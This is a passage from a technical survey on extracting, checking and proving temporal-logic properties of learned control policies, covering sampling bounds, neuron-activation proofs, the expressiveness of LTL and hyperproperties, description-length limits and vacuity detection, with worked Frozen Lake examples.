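The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the formula before looking at the runs, but extraction programs choose a formula because it fits the runs. If a program picks from 7,314 candidates, the number of formulas of size 5 or less in the earlier example, any of them might have passed by luck. Allowing for this means solving 7,314 × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If the chosen formula also holds on 3,000 new runs, the bound returns to 0.1%.

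A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. The example policy could complete any number of runs on dry ice without falling in, but on slippery ice it falls in with probability at least 1/3. When the robot leaves cell 0, it goes to cell 4 with probability 1/2. With the odds given earlier for cells 4 and 8, the chance of a fall is therefore at least 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3.

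In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) propose sampling for regulators who can't inspect a policy's internals. In one test, they recorded 100 runs of a policy that plays *Mario Kart* and checked them against STL rules, such as a speed limit. Even if all 100 runs followed the rules, that would only bound the violation rate at about 3%, for one track under fixed conditions. They say they don't address how to cover more situations or find rare failures. They do get more information from each run by calculating its robustness, which measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates a rule. If the worst violation is far more severe than the average one, they recommend searching for edge cases.

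Sampling works for a network of any size, and tests on a real robot need no model of the environment.

### Rules proved from the weights

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) infer rules of the form "precondition implies output" from the activity of a network's neurons. In the networks they study, each neuron calculates a weighted sum. If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is "off" and outputs zero. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear function, whose behaviour is easy to calculate.

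Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two layers of two neurons:

- In the first layer, neuron a receives x₁ − x₂ and neuron b receives x₁ + x₂.
- In the second layer, neuron c receives 0.5a − 0.2b and neuron d receives −0.5a + 0.1b.
- The network chooses class 1 if c is greater than d.

When a is on and b is off, x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Since b is zero, c receives 0.5a, which is positive, and d receives −0.5a, which is negative, so d is off. The network therefore outputs class 1 for every input in this region. These two inequalities are the precondition, and the proof required no test runs.

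Gopinath and colleagues find such rules in two ways. One method records the status of every neuron for a single input, then removes conditions as long as a solver can prove that the remaining ones still guarantee the output. The other method, which takes less computation, records the statuses in one layer for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, which a solver can try to prove.

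They tested the methods on a 300-neuron network that advises drones on avoiding collisions. They proved 3,600 rules about regions of inputs, and each proof took about a minute. Together, the rules cover 5,532 of the roughly 384,000 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule. A rule about the fifth layer matched 109,417 inputs, but they had to narrow it twice before the solver could prove it. The rules that cover the most inputs are also the hardest to use as explanations, because a condition such as "neuron 12 is on" means nothing to most readers.

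When a rule has been proved, the size of the region the proof covers matters as much as the proof itself. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which also allows thresholds on neuron values. The tool first tries to prove a rule for a box that surrounds all the recorded inputs matching the rule. If that fails, it fixes the layer's values to those of a single input, and if that fails too, it fixes the input itself. The last attempt always succeeds, because it covers only one input, which has already been tested.

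Dathathri, Gao and Murray, in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, work backwards from an action to its pre-image, the set of all inputs for which the network chooses that action. An exact description may need exponentially many pieces, so they calculate two simpler regions, an over-approximation that contains the whole pre-image and an under-approximation that lies inside it. They start at the last layer and look for a few linear inequalities that hold for every value leading to the chosen action but not for sampled values that lead to another one. They then repeat this layer by layer back to the inputs.

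For a network that balances a pole on a cart, the over-approximation for "push left" is just two linear inequalities joined by "or". A controller that follows this rule gets a perfect score. Unlike an extracted tree, the regions have a proven relation to the network, so proofs that use them apply to the network itself. For example, the researchers proved that if all four state variables start within 0.1 of zero, then one step later the pole's angular velocity is at most 0.5. When they tried a limit of 0.3, the solver found a counterexample.

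The running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses linear bounds, which are faster to compute, and splits the input region into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose. It can stop at any time and still return a valid answer. It can also prove that a property holds for at least a given share of inputs, for example that a network chooses the right parking space from at least 90% of the positions in an area. Such a result needs no confidence level, but it counts all positions equally, even if cars rarely stop at some of them.

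Activation patterns involve a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, which Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured on images of handwritten digits. Their pattern for a digit includes every neuron that has the same status in at least a share δ of the digit's training images. A lower δ lets in more neurons, so fewer images match. For the digit zero, they found:

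| δ | Test images of zero that match (out of 980) | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 967 | 20 |
| 99% | 775 | 1 |
| 95% | 376 | 0 |

They then used a solver to prove that no image matching a pattern can get the wrong label. The patterns they proved this for cover up to 84% of the test images. The usual approach, which proves that small changes to a training image don't affect its label, covers none of them.

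In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarge the proved regions by removing every neuron that the proof doesn't need. In one slice of a collision-avoidance network's inputs, this raised the proved share of the region for one piece of advice from 26.36% to 32.43%. More than two thirds of that region is still unproved, even though the network is small. For the image network VGG-19, they could only estimate which neurons matter, because the network is too large for current verification programs.

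### From single decisions to whole runs

Each of these rules describes a single decision. "At cell 8, the policy moves right" is one step in a proof of "G not hole". The proof also needs a rule for every other cell the robot can reach, and the fact that moving right from cell 8 on dry ice leads to cell 9.

If the environment has infinitely many states and runs have no time limit, there may be no way to finish such a proof automatically. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every neural controller and environment of a simple kind, whether the system is certain to reach a given condition eventually. "F goal" is a property of this type. Their proof encodes the tape of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, in two real numbers in the environment's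 state. The closed loop carries out the machine's steps and reaches the condition only if the machine halts. Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts. The result holds even if the environment involves no chance.

Many individual properties can still be proved. The lake has only 16 cells, so a program can check all of them, and an inductive invariant like the one Zhu and colleagues used may prove a property of an infinite system. But any automatic method must fail on some systems unless it limits the number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues show that the problem is decidable with such a limit, although solving it can still take an extreme amount of computation. "The robot reaches the goal within 100 moves" is therefore a safer property to try to prove automatically than "the robot eventually reaches the goal".

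### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Even a sound and tight property is only behaviourally faithful, meaning it matches what the policy does. A description is mechanistically faithful if it also identifies the process that produces the actions.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define the difference for self-driving policies that write out their reasoning. Their policy describes the scene, justifies a decision, names a manoeuvre such as "yield", then outputs a path for the car. Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no other route to restore the original plan.

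Such tests are hard to use in training, so the researchers check consistency instead. They ask five questions, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the path carries out the manoeuvre. They prove that a mechanistically faithful policy would pass all five checks, assuming a perfect judge. But a policy that passes isn't necessarily faithful, because it could write consistent text and calculate its path without using that text.

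Rewarding consistency during training raised the share of fully consistent outputs on German roads to 61.4%, from 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths. The researchers also edited hazards into 66 driving scenes. One rival policy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but then sped up. The policy trained for consistency gave an appropriate explanation and a matching path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.6%) for the best rival. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are too small to show much.

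An extracted formula is further from the mechanism than written reasoning is, because the policy doesn't use it to compute its actions. Editing the formula therefore can't change what the policy does. People can still change the things the formula mentions. In the earlier example of the car that brakes for pedestrians, they can edit the pedestrian out of the image, leave the crossing's stripes in, and see whether the car still brakes.

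Activation rules and circuits refer to the network's own parts, so they are closer to the mechanism, but a proof that a circuit matches the network doesn't show that it is the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six components whose output always equals its second input. One component produces this output on its own, and two others produce it together, without the first. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, but they give different accounts of how it computes its output.

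## The trade-off between expressiveness and faithfulness

How faithful a property can be depends on what its language can express, which is determined by its operators, such as "always" and "until", and its atomic propositions, such as "hole" and "goal". If either set is too limited, some behaviour can't be described, but extending the set has drawbacks.

### What the operators cannot express

Suppose a robot scans the ice for holes at every even step and may also scan at odd steps. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that linear temporal logic (LTL) has no formula for this pattern. With p for "scanning", the obvious attempt is "p, and G (p implies X not p), and G (not p implies X p)", which wrongly rejects a robot that scans at every step because it forces p to alternate strictly.

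Wolper's proof uses infinite traces on which p is true at every position except one. Such a trace breaks the rule if the exception falls on an even position. Wolper showed that a formula with n X operators has the same truth value on all of these traces whose exception comes after position n. This is because F, G and U treat all later positions alike, so only X can count steps, one per operator. A formula with five X operators therefore can't distinguish an exception at position 6, which breaks the rule, from one at position 7, which doesn't.

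A state machine for the same rule needs only three states: "even", "odd" and "failed". So some small state machines have no equivalent LTL formula, although every LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent state machine. On runs of at most 100 steps, a formula can express the rule by listing the 51 even positions, but it would be hard to read.

Wolper filled this gap in LTL by adding operators defined by simple grammars. One such grammar generates the repeating pattern "p, anything, p, anything". The extended logic can express everything that a regular expression can, and deciding whether some trace satisfies a given formula stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL.

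Adding a proposition to the labels can also make up for a missing operator. With the proposition "even step", the formula "G (even step implies p)" expresses the rule. Wolper also considered introducing such propositions within the formula itself. This is more elegant, but the time needed to decide whether a formula is satisfiable then grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Comparing one run with another

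An LTL formula is true or false of one run, or trace, at a time. Some important questions about a policy require comparing several runs, such as whether a hidden input ever affects the policy's actions. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) named conditions on sets of runs hyperproperties. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, whereas a trace property is a set of permitted traces.

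If a delivery robot can see whether a customer has a premium account, no LTL formula can express the requirement that the account never affects which way the robot turns at a certain fork. Policy A always turns left there and policy B always turns right, so both ignore the account. Policy C turns left for premium customers and right for everyone else. Every run of C is also a possible run of A or B. A formula expressing the requirement would be true of every run of A and B, so it would also be true of every run of C, even though C violates the requirement.

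The same limit applies to "race never affects the decision" and to "the car would have braked without the stripes". A tester can get around it by running two copies of the policy, with the hidden input changed in one, and treating each pair of runs as a single trace. "G (both copies choose the same action)" is then an ordinary LTL formula. But someone has to set up that comparison deliberately, because a program that searches separate runs will never find it.

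A probability also describes a whole set of runs. One run in which the robot slides into a hole doesn't contradict "the robot avoids the holes with a probability above 0.76", so the program that compared groups of campsite policies needed more than LTL.

### Features that nobody named

More expressive operators can't make up for a missing proposition. If the only propositions are "hole" and "goal", no formula in any logic can distinguish between the three six-move routes across the lake.

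Giving each of the 16 cells its own proposition would solve this, but a search program would then have more formulas to try. The number of formulas of the form "p U q" with two different propositions rises from 2, when the only propositions are "goal" and "hole", to 240 when there are 16. A formula about cells 8 and 9 also means less to most readers than one about holes.

In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) found that their program's vocabulary limited what it could learn about blackjack. The program learns formulas that compare quantities in a record of play, such as the player's total and the dealer's card. One strategy was to stand (stop taking cards) on 17 or more. The program could not discover that 17 matters, so the researchers had to add it to the records as a constant. A cruder version, which treated each binary digit of a number as a separate proposition,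 came close without the added constant. It learned to stand whenever the digit worth 16 is 1, which in blackjack means a total of 16 or more.

A vocabulary can also be too coarse. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested an older method that explains when a policy takes an action by listing combinations of "low" and "high" inputs. The method gave no explanation for two of the paper's four problems. In the recorded runs, every combination of "low" and "high" had occurred with the action, so no combination could show when the policy would take it.

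### Describing a policy exactly

With enough propositions and suitable operators, a formula can describe a finite system completely. Logicians call this a characteristic formula. For the lake, it would state where the robot starts and then have one clause for each cell it can reach. On slippery ice, where the policy moves right from cell 8, the clause for that cell is:

- whenever the robot is at cell 8, its next cell is 4, 9 or 12, and each of the three is possible.

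LTL can express the first part of this clause but not the second, because "each is possible" compares different continuations from the same cell. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express both, since its operators distinguish between what happens on every run from a cell and what happens on at least one. A further extension is needed to state how likely each next cell is.

A system satisfies a characteristic formula exactly when it is behaviourally equivalent to the system the formula describes. Two systems are equivalent if a single pairing of their states is a simulation relation in both directions, so that each system can match every step the other takes. Equivalent states can share a clause, so the formula needs only one clause for each group of equivalent states.

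Using one clause for each group of equivalent states makes the formula much shorter when many states behave alike. If a system has 10,000 states and no two are equivalent, the formula has 10,000 clauses and is at least as long as a table of the policy's actions. It is perfectly faithful, but a reader would learn nothing more from it than from the table.

### Most policies have no short description

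One might hope that a cleverer formula could be much shorter. For most policies this is impossible, as a simple count shows.

There are 4^10,000, or 16^5,000, policies that choose one of 4 actions in each of 10,000 states. If formulas are strings over an alphabet of 16 symbols, fewer than 16^5,000 / 15 of them are shorter than 5,000 symbols. Each formula can single out at most one policy, so at least 14 out of every 15 policies need a formula of 5,000 symbols or more. Fewer than one policy in a trillion has a formula of 4,990 symbols or fewer.

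The choice of operators doesn't affect this, because the argument depends only on the number of possible strings. Using 1,024 different symbols helps somewhat, lowering the threshold from 5,000 to 2,000, but the reader then has to know what they all mean.

Most policies need a long description even if it only has to be approximate. Suppose a description only has to match the policy's action in 90% of the states. Each description then covers about 2^6,270 policies, but there are 2^20,000 policies, so most still need a description of about 3,400 symbols.

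*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the same kind of count to functions that give a random yes or no for each input. Rao claims that even explanations almost as long as the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation that lists 60% of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

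### Are trained policies typical?

Trained policies aren't picked at random, so they may have short descriptions even if most policies don't. The count concerns most policies, not any particular one. For example, in an empty grid of 100 by 100 cells, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, "move right until the last column, then move down" completely describes one good policy for all 10,000 cells.

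On the same grid, a sensible policy can also be hard to describe exactly. In each of the 9,801 cells outside the last row and column, moving right and moving down are equally good, so 2^9,801 policies always take a shortest route. A trained network will follow one of them, and its choices between equally good moves may depend on chance details of training. If those choices are as irregular as coin flips, describing its policy exactly would take about 2,450 symbols, although "it always takes a shortest route to the goal" covers everything its owner is likely to care about.

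The decision trees described earlier show that cart-pole has a very simple solution, since three nodes were enough for a perfect score. The half-cheetah tree, however, was enormous and still did worse than the network. Shorter descriptions of the half-cheetah policy may exist in another language, but nobody would find them by reading the tree.

Many trained policies have a short description in the form of a program that simulates the environment and repeats the training from the same random seed. This program reproduces the policy exactly and can be far shorter than the network's list of weights. But it is useless as an explanation, because the only way to learn from it what the policy does is to run it. Trained policies therefore don't always need long descriptions, though this example doesn't show that they have short readable ones.

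### Theorems about explanations simpler than the model

Several results use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, to make the conflict between simplicity and faithfulness more precise. Rao proves that any explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant must differ from the model on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, it would itself be a program for the model, shorter than the shortest possible one.

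This theorem, like Rudin's argument that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, is about surrogates and doesn't apply to a single property such as "G not hole". Even for a surrogate, a difference on one input may not matter. Rao also proves the converse for simple models, which a description of equal complexity can explain without error.

Rao calculates an upper limit on how long an explanation of a smooth function must be to reach a given accuracy. The method divides the space of inputs into boxes and lists one output for each. If each input needs ten intervals, a function of two inputs needs 100 boxes and a function of six needs a million. A function with a regular shape, such as a straight line, needs a much shorter explanation.

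Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that if a system performs well in a complex environment, an explanation of it cannot be both short and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of each of the system's outputs to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang require the explanation to be short rather than interpretable because shortness is easier to define, and because people can't understand an explanation that is too long to read and remember.

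Their main inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here x is an input and y is the right output for it. Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives that output, ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. The inequality holds because an explanation can help to compress the right output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate Q and then use a standard code to specify y in about −log Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the encoded output form a program that produces y from x, so their total length can't be much less than C(y | x). If the right outputs are complex and the system usually gives them, the explanation has to be long.

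This inequality excludes nothing for a policy that picks one of four actions at a time, because two bits are enough to specify any action. C(y | x) therefore never exceeds a small constant, however complex the whole policy is. The theorem matters for systems whose individual outputs are long, such as texts, images, or whole plans treated as one output. The count of 4^10,000 policies is the more informative argument for single actions.

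Suzuki and Wang also point out that the conflict they describe disappears if a short program can do the task well. They doubt that one can for tasks like writing text, because nothing worked well enough before large language models, but they present this as a hypothesis. They advise explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use instead of looking for completely faithful explanations. An extracted property already does this if someone has chosen the right part of the behaviour.

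A model's complexity can be a weak predictor of how detailed its explanation needs to be. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, had one copy of a small language model describe fitted equations in words, and another copy reconstruct each equation from the description. If the result didn't match, they asked for a more detailed description. They obtained a faithful description in 84% of 250 runs. Longer equations tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28. For four of the five datasets, repeated attempts at the same equation varied more than attempts at different equations. The equations had at most 17 parts, so they may be a poor guide to policies.

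### What a richer language costs

A richer language contains every formula of the weaker one, so its most faithful formula is at least as faithful as the weaker language's. On slippery ice, for instance, no sound LTL property distinguishes the example policy from any other, but a language with probabilities can express one that does. People using a weaker language have to settle for a partial or false description, while those using a richer one may fail to find the good description, be unable to check or read it, or pick one that fits only the recorded runs.

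Finding a short formula is hard even in very simple languages. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) first studied this question and showed that the problem is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find an answer in every case. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extended the result to full LTL on infinite traces by showing that any satisfiability problem can be turned into a problem of learning a formula, and did the same for CTL.

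Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, also considered alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about. Learning is NP-complete for all three logics if formulas may contain any number of operators that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until". If the number of these operators has a fixed limit, learning is harder for some of the logics than for others.

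Most of this difficulty comes from requiring a short formula, since a program can quickly write a long, overfitted one that lists differences between runs. The search therefore remains hard when the operators are restricted, although restricting them may help. State machines can express more than LTL, but small ones are also hard to learn. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) recounts a 1993 proof by Pitt and Warmuth that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a machine within a polynomial factor of the smallest size.

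Roy and colleagues, who learned properties from accepted runs alone, note that checking whether one description is narrower than another is inherently harder for LTL formulas than for deterministic state machines. This let them learn state machines without the generated counterexamples they needed for formulas. A formula is often shorter than the equivalent machine, but working out what the formula rules out takes more computation.

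Kouteili and colleagues use an even richer language, a version of temporal stream logic for finite traces. It can express how a quantity changes, as in "x becomes x + 1", and compare one quantity with another. No algorithm can decide, for every formula in this logic, whether some controller could guarantee it, but the problem becomes decidable with a fixed limit on the length of the runs.

A richer language also gives a program more chances to fit the recorded runs by luck. An earlier calculation showed how choosing among 7,314 formulas weakens the conclusion that one can draw from 3,000 runs without a violation. The same calculation can allow for every string of a given length, again with 16 symbols:

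| Length of the formula | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 symbols | 1.0% |
| 100 symbols | 8.9% |
| 1,000 symbols | 60% |

Many of these strings aren't valid formulas, so the table is somewhat too pessimistic. Still, even if a long formula fits 3,000 runs, that may be almost no evidence that it will fit the next one. If new runs are easy to collect, checking the chosen formula on them avoids this problem, whatever the formula's length.

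### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a related trade-off. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower limits on each network's accuracy in 102 different ways. All these limits are true, but some are much tighter than others. These are averages over the 151 networks, whose actual accuracy was 99.92%:

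| Method of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more knowledge of how the paths work | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs use the explanation that the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to assume the largest possible error. Gross and colleagues found that these assumed errors add up quickly from one part to the next, even where the actual errors are small. For some of their shortest proofs, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is less than 0.001%.

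The first reduction in length made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by only a little under five percentage points. The trade-off also depends on the method. The methods in the last two rows take about the same number of operations, but the better one proves twice the accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats an explanation as good if it allows a combination of tightness and brevity that was not possible before.

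These networks are classifiers, and their task is simple enough to check by brute force. A proof about a policy would also have to account for how the environment responds to each action, so worst-case assumptions could add up over more steps.

### Finer categories in textual explanations

Terra and colleagues varied the vocabulary directly. They recorded about 10,000 steps from trained policies for cart-pole, a simulated lunar lander, a car in a valley and a set of mobile-phone antennas. Their program sorts each input into levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", groups similar states, and lists the conditions under which the policy takes each action. To test the explanations, they turned these conditions into rules and compared the rules' actions with the policy's. Averaged over the four problems, the results were:

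| Levels per input | Number of conditions | Fidelity | F1 score | Conditions listed for more than one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 74.7% | 59.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 78.5% | 70.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 76.8% | 69.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 80.2% | 75.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 21.3 | 79.8% | 75.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 79.4% | 74.3 | 0.3 |

The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, gives rare actions more weight than fidelity does. Most of the improvement came from the third level, which added only about one condition. After five levels, the explanations were no more accurate, and more of the recorded states matched none of the listed conditions.

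Closer imitation also didn't guarantee better control. For the car in the valley, the rules with five levels matched the policy best and got the car out fastest. With seven levels, the F1 score fell only slightly, from 86.9 to 84.5, but the average result dropped sharply, from −69 to −88, where −100 means failure in every run.

Setting the boundaries between levels where the policy tends to change its action gave better F1 scores than dividing the data at the median. But labels such as "high" may then no longer mean what experts expect. In an example from Terra and colleagues, an engineer calls a signal "high" above 13 decibels, while the policy's behaviour suggests a boundary at 10. Using the engineer's boundary makes the explanation easier for the engineer to understand but less faithful to the policy.

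### A language that can compare quantities

Kouteili and colleagues offer the best evidence for a richer language. They gave their program recorded games of Frozen Lake on dry ice, as lists of coordinates for the player, the goal and each hole, but didn't give it the rules. The program first worked out that the coordinates change by adding or subtracting 1, and then looked for formulas that separate won games from lost ones. Another program built a controller from the formulas.

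From two won and two lost games, the program learned two formulas, "eventually reach the goal" and "never move up". The second fitted all four games by accident. The controller built from these formulas went straight down into a hole. When the researchers added that game to the examples, the program replaced "never move up" with a formula that said to avoid two of the holes. The next controller fell into the third hole, and after that the program found the right formula.

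In the main test, a controller derived from 12 won and 12 lost games on a single board won on all 50 test boards, which had the holes and the goal in different places. Three methods that imitate recorded moves won on only 32 to 42 of the 50, even after training on 1,000 won games on varied boards. The difference is plausible because the rule "the player is never where a hole is" applies to any board, while a list of moves that worked on one board does not. However, the imitation methods had no lost games to learn from, so the language may not explain the whole difference.

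Rules learned in the richer language still reflected accidental features of the training examples. In a similar game, the player has to walk around a cliff. Training on boards where the cliff was one row high produced a rule to stay out of the bottom row except at its two ends. The resulting controller won only 17 of 50 games on boards with cliffs up to three rows high. When the training boards varied in the same way as the test boards, the new controller won all 50.

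Kouteili and colleagues also say that encoding numbers as binary digits, as ordinary LTL requires, makes formulas longer, but their printed examples don't support this. One binary formula for Frozen Lake is "eventually, the second digit of x is 1", which is shorter than "eventually, x equals the goal's x and y equals the goal's y". On a four-by-four board, the binary formula means the player eventually reaches the right half. It fits the recorded games but has nothing to do with the goal, and would be the wrong aim on a board with the goal on the left. The researchers judged the binary formulas by reading them and did not build controllers from them, so the win rates don't directly compare the two languages.

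Some of the success also came from restricting the search. When the program looked for the shortest formula of any form, it often returned only "eventually reach the goal", which leaves out the holes. The researchers therefore had it search separately for two formulas, one for something that must eventually happen and one for something that must always hold.

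## True formulas that do not explain the behaviour

Even in a well-chosen language, a formula can be vacuously true of every run, meaning that some part of it has no effect on whether it is true. For example, "G (request implies F grant)" means that a grant eventually follows every request. If a server never receives a request, the formula is true regardless of "F grant", and it would stay true even if the code for granting requests were broken.

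### Testing whether a part matters

A formula may pass verification only because of a mistake in the formula or in the model of the system. Engineers have little reason to look for such a mistake, because the verification program can show them a run to examine only when it finds a violation. Kupferman and Vardi (2003) credit Beer and colleagues with a method for detecting these cases, and extend it to all of linear temporal logic (LTL) in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*.

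The test replaces one part of the formula with a constant that makes the formula as hard to satisfy as possible, then checks the modified formula. The constant is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number. The left side of "implies" counts as negated, because "p implies q" means "not p, or q".

Replacing "grant" with "false" gives "G (request implies F false)". Since "F false" can never be true, this means "G not request". The server without requests satisfies the new formula too, so "grant" does not affect whether the original formula holds for this server. If a server receives requests and grants them, the new formula fails, and any run that violates it contains a request followed by a grant. Engineers call such a run an interesting witness because it satisfies the original formula non-trivially.

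*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the same test to single recorded runs of real-valued signals. One of its examples is

F[0,10] (speed > 100 or F[0,10] (speed > 80)).

In the condition "speed is above 80 or above 100", the comparison with 100 never matters, because a speed above 100 is also above 80. The formula has this fault whatever the system does. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops ways to find such faults without looking at a system.

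Replacing one part at a time can mislead. Run A, the successful crossing of the lake, satisfies both halves of "F goal or G not hole". The formula stays true if we replace only "goal" or only "hole", so each part seems unnecessary, but it becomes false if we replace both. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004), in *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, therefore also look for parts that are vacuous together. Repetition causes the opposite error. "G (hole implies hole)" is true of every run, but on run B, which ends in a hole, replacing either "hole" alone makes the formula false, so both seem to matter.

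The test also can't detect redundant clauses. In "F goal and G not hole", replacing "hole" with "true" makes the whole formula false on every run, so the test always counts "hole" as relevant. Yet deleting "G not hole" would not change which runs satisfy the formula on this lake, because a fall ends the run. Detecting this redundancy requires deleting the clause and checking whether any run that is possible in the environment becomes acceptable.

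### Two routes with the same outcome

Bacchiani uses the test to examine learned policies. In the main example, a robot crosses a frozen lake on which one square has the label "act" and another has the label "reset". The specification is

F goal and G not hole and G (act implies F reset).

The last clause requires a visit to "reset" after any visit to "act". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves without a fall. One passes through "act" and later through "reset", and the other never touches "act". To test whether "reset" mattered, we replace it with "false", which turns the last clause into "G not act":

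| | Route through "act" and "reset" | Route that avoids "act" |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | true | true |
| Formula with "G not act" as its last clause | false | true |
| Did "reset" matter? | yes | no |
| Conditional vacuity score | 0 | 1 |

The conditional vacuity score of a policy is

V = 1 − Pr(the part matters | the run satisfies the formula).

A part matters on a run if the run satisfies the original formula but violates the version with the replacement. A policy that always takes the first route has V = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always takes the second has V = 1 − 0 = 1. Suppose a third policy avoids "act" in 60% of its runs, passes through both squares in 20%, and falls into a hole in the remaining 20%. The falls don't count, so V = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. V is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

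Recorded runs are enough to estimate this score. In *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) followed an agent as it learned to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. Their program marks a rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at each step of a run. Early in training, they checked "G (key implies F open door)" on 25 runs. The agent picked up the key but failed to open the door in 20 runs, never picked up the key in four, and picked up the key and opened the door in one. The rule is therefore true of five runs, or 20%, but "open door" made no difference in four of those five, so the score is 0.8.

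### Whether the environment left a choice

A policy with a score of 1 may have avoided "act" when it could have gone through it, or it may have had no other way to succeed on that map. To tell these cases apart, Bacchiani calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a given probability. In the example, the floor is 0, because a policy can succeed by going through "act" and "reset". The score of 1 for the other route is therefore due to the policy. If holes surrounded "act", the floor would be 1, and we would learn nothing about the policy from a score of 1.

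Whole formulas need a similar check. Suppose an extraction program returns "F goal implies G not hole", or in words, "if the robot reaches the goal, it never enters a hole". This sounds like evidence of careful navigation, but on the lake it is true whatever the robot does. Comparing the example policy with other policies on dry ice makes this clear:

| Formula | Example policy | Random moves | Worst possible policy |
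|---|---|---|---|
| F goal implies G not hole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| G not hole | 100% | 1.4% | 0% |
| F goal | 100% | 1.4% | 0% |

The top formula describes the lake rather than the policy, and its tightness is zero. The other two formulas describe the policy, since a robot that moves at random satisfies them in only about one run in seventy. Calculating the last column requires a model of the environment, but a simulator is enough to estimate the column for random moves.

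Comparing a policy with other competent policies is more informative than comparing it with random moves, because a formula can fail for random moves and still be true of every competent policy. When Roy and colleagues looked for formulas that separate two groups of policies, their method excluded any formula that the environment forces to be true, because it has the same probability in both groups. It also excluded habits that both groups had learned, such as avoiding the holes. For the drone whose roll angle changed whenever its yaw angle did, a good test would be to fly the same aircraft with a different controller. If the pattern persisted, it would probably be due to the aircraft.

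### Six situations behind the same figures

Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward:

- the ordinary reward for the task;
- a final reward, paid only if the run satisfies the formula;
- a progress reward, which adds payments for getting closer to satisfying the formula.

Most environments had 50 training runs for each reward. The audit sorts the results into six regimes, which a report of success rates and rewards alone would not distinguish:

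| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Policies with equal success and equal task reward differ in how vacuous they are | Frozen Lake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the training reward | Taxi |
| Attenuation | The role of the clause varies, but not systematically with the reward | An office task in which the agent may collect coffee or mail first |
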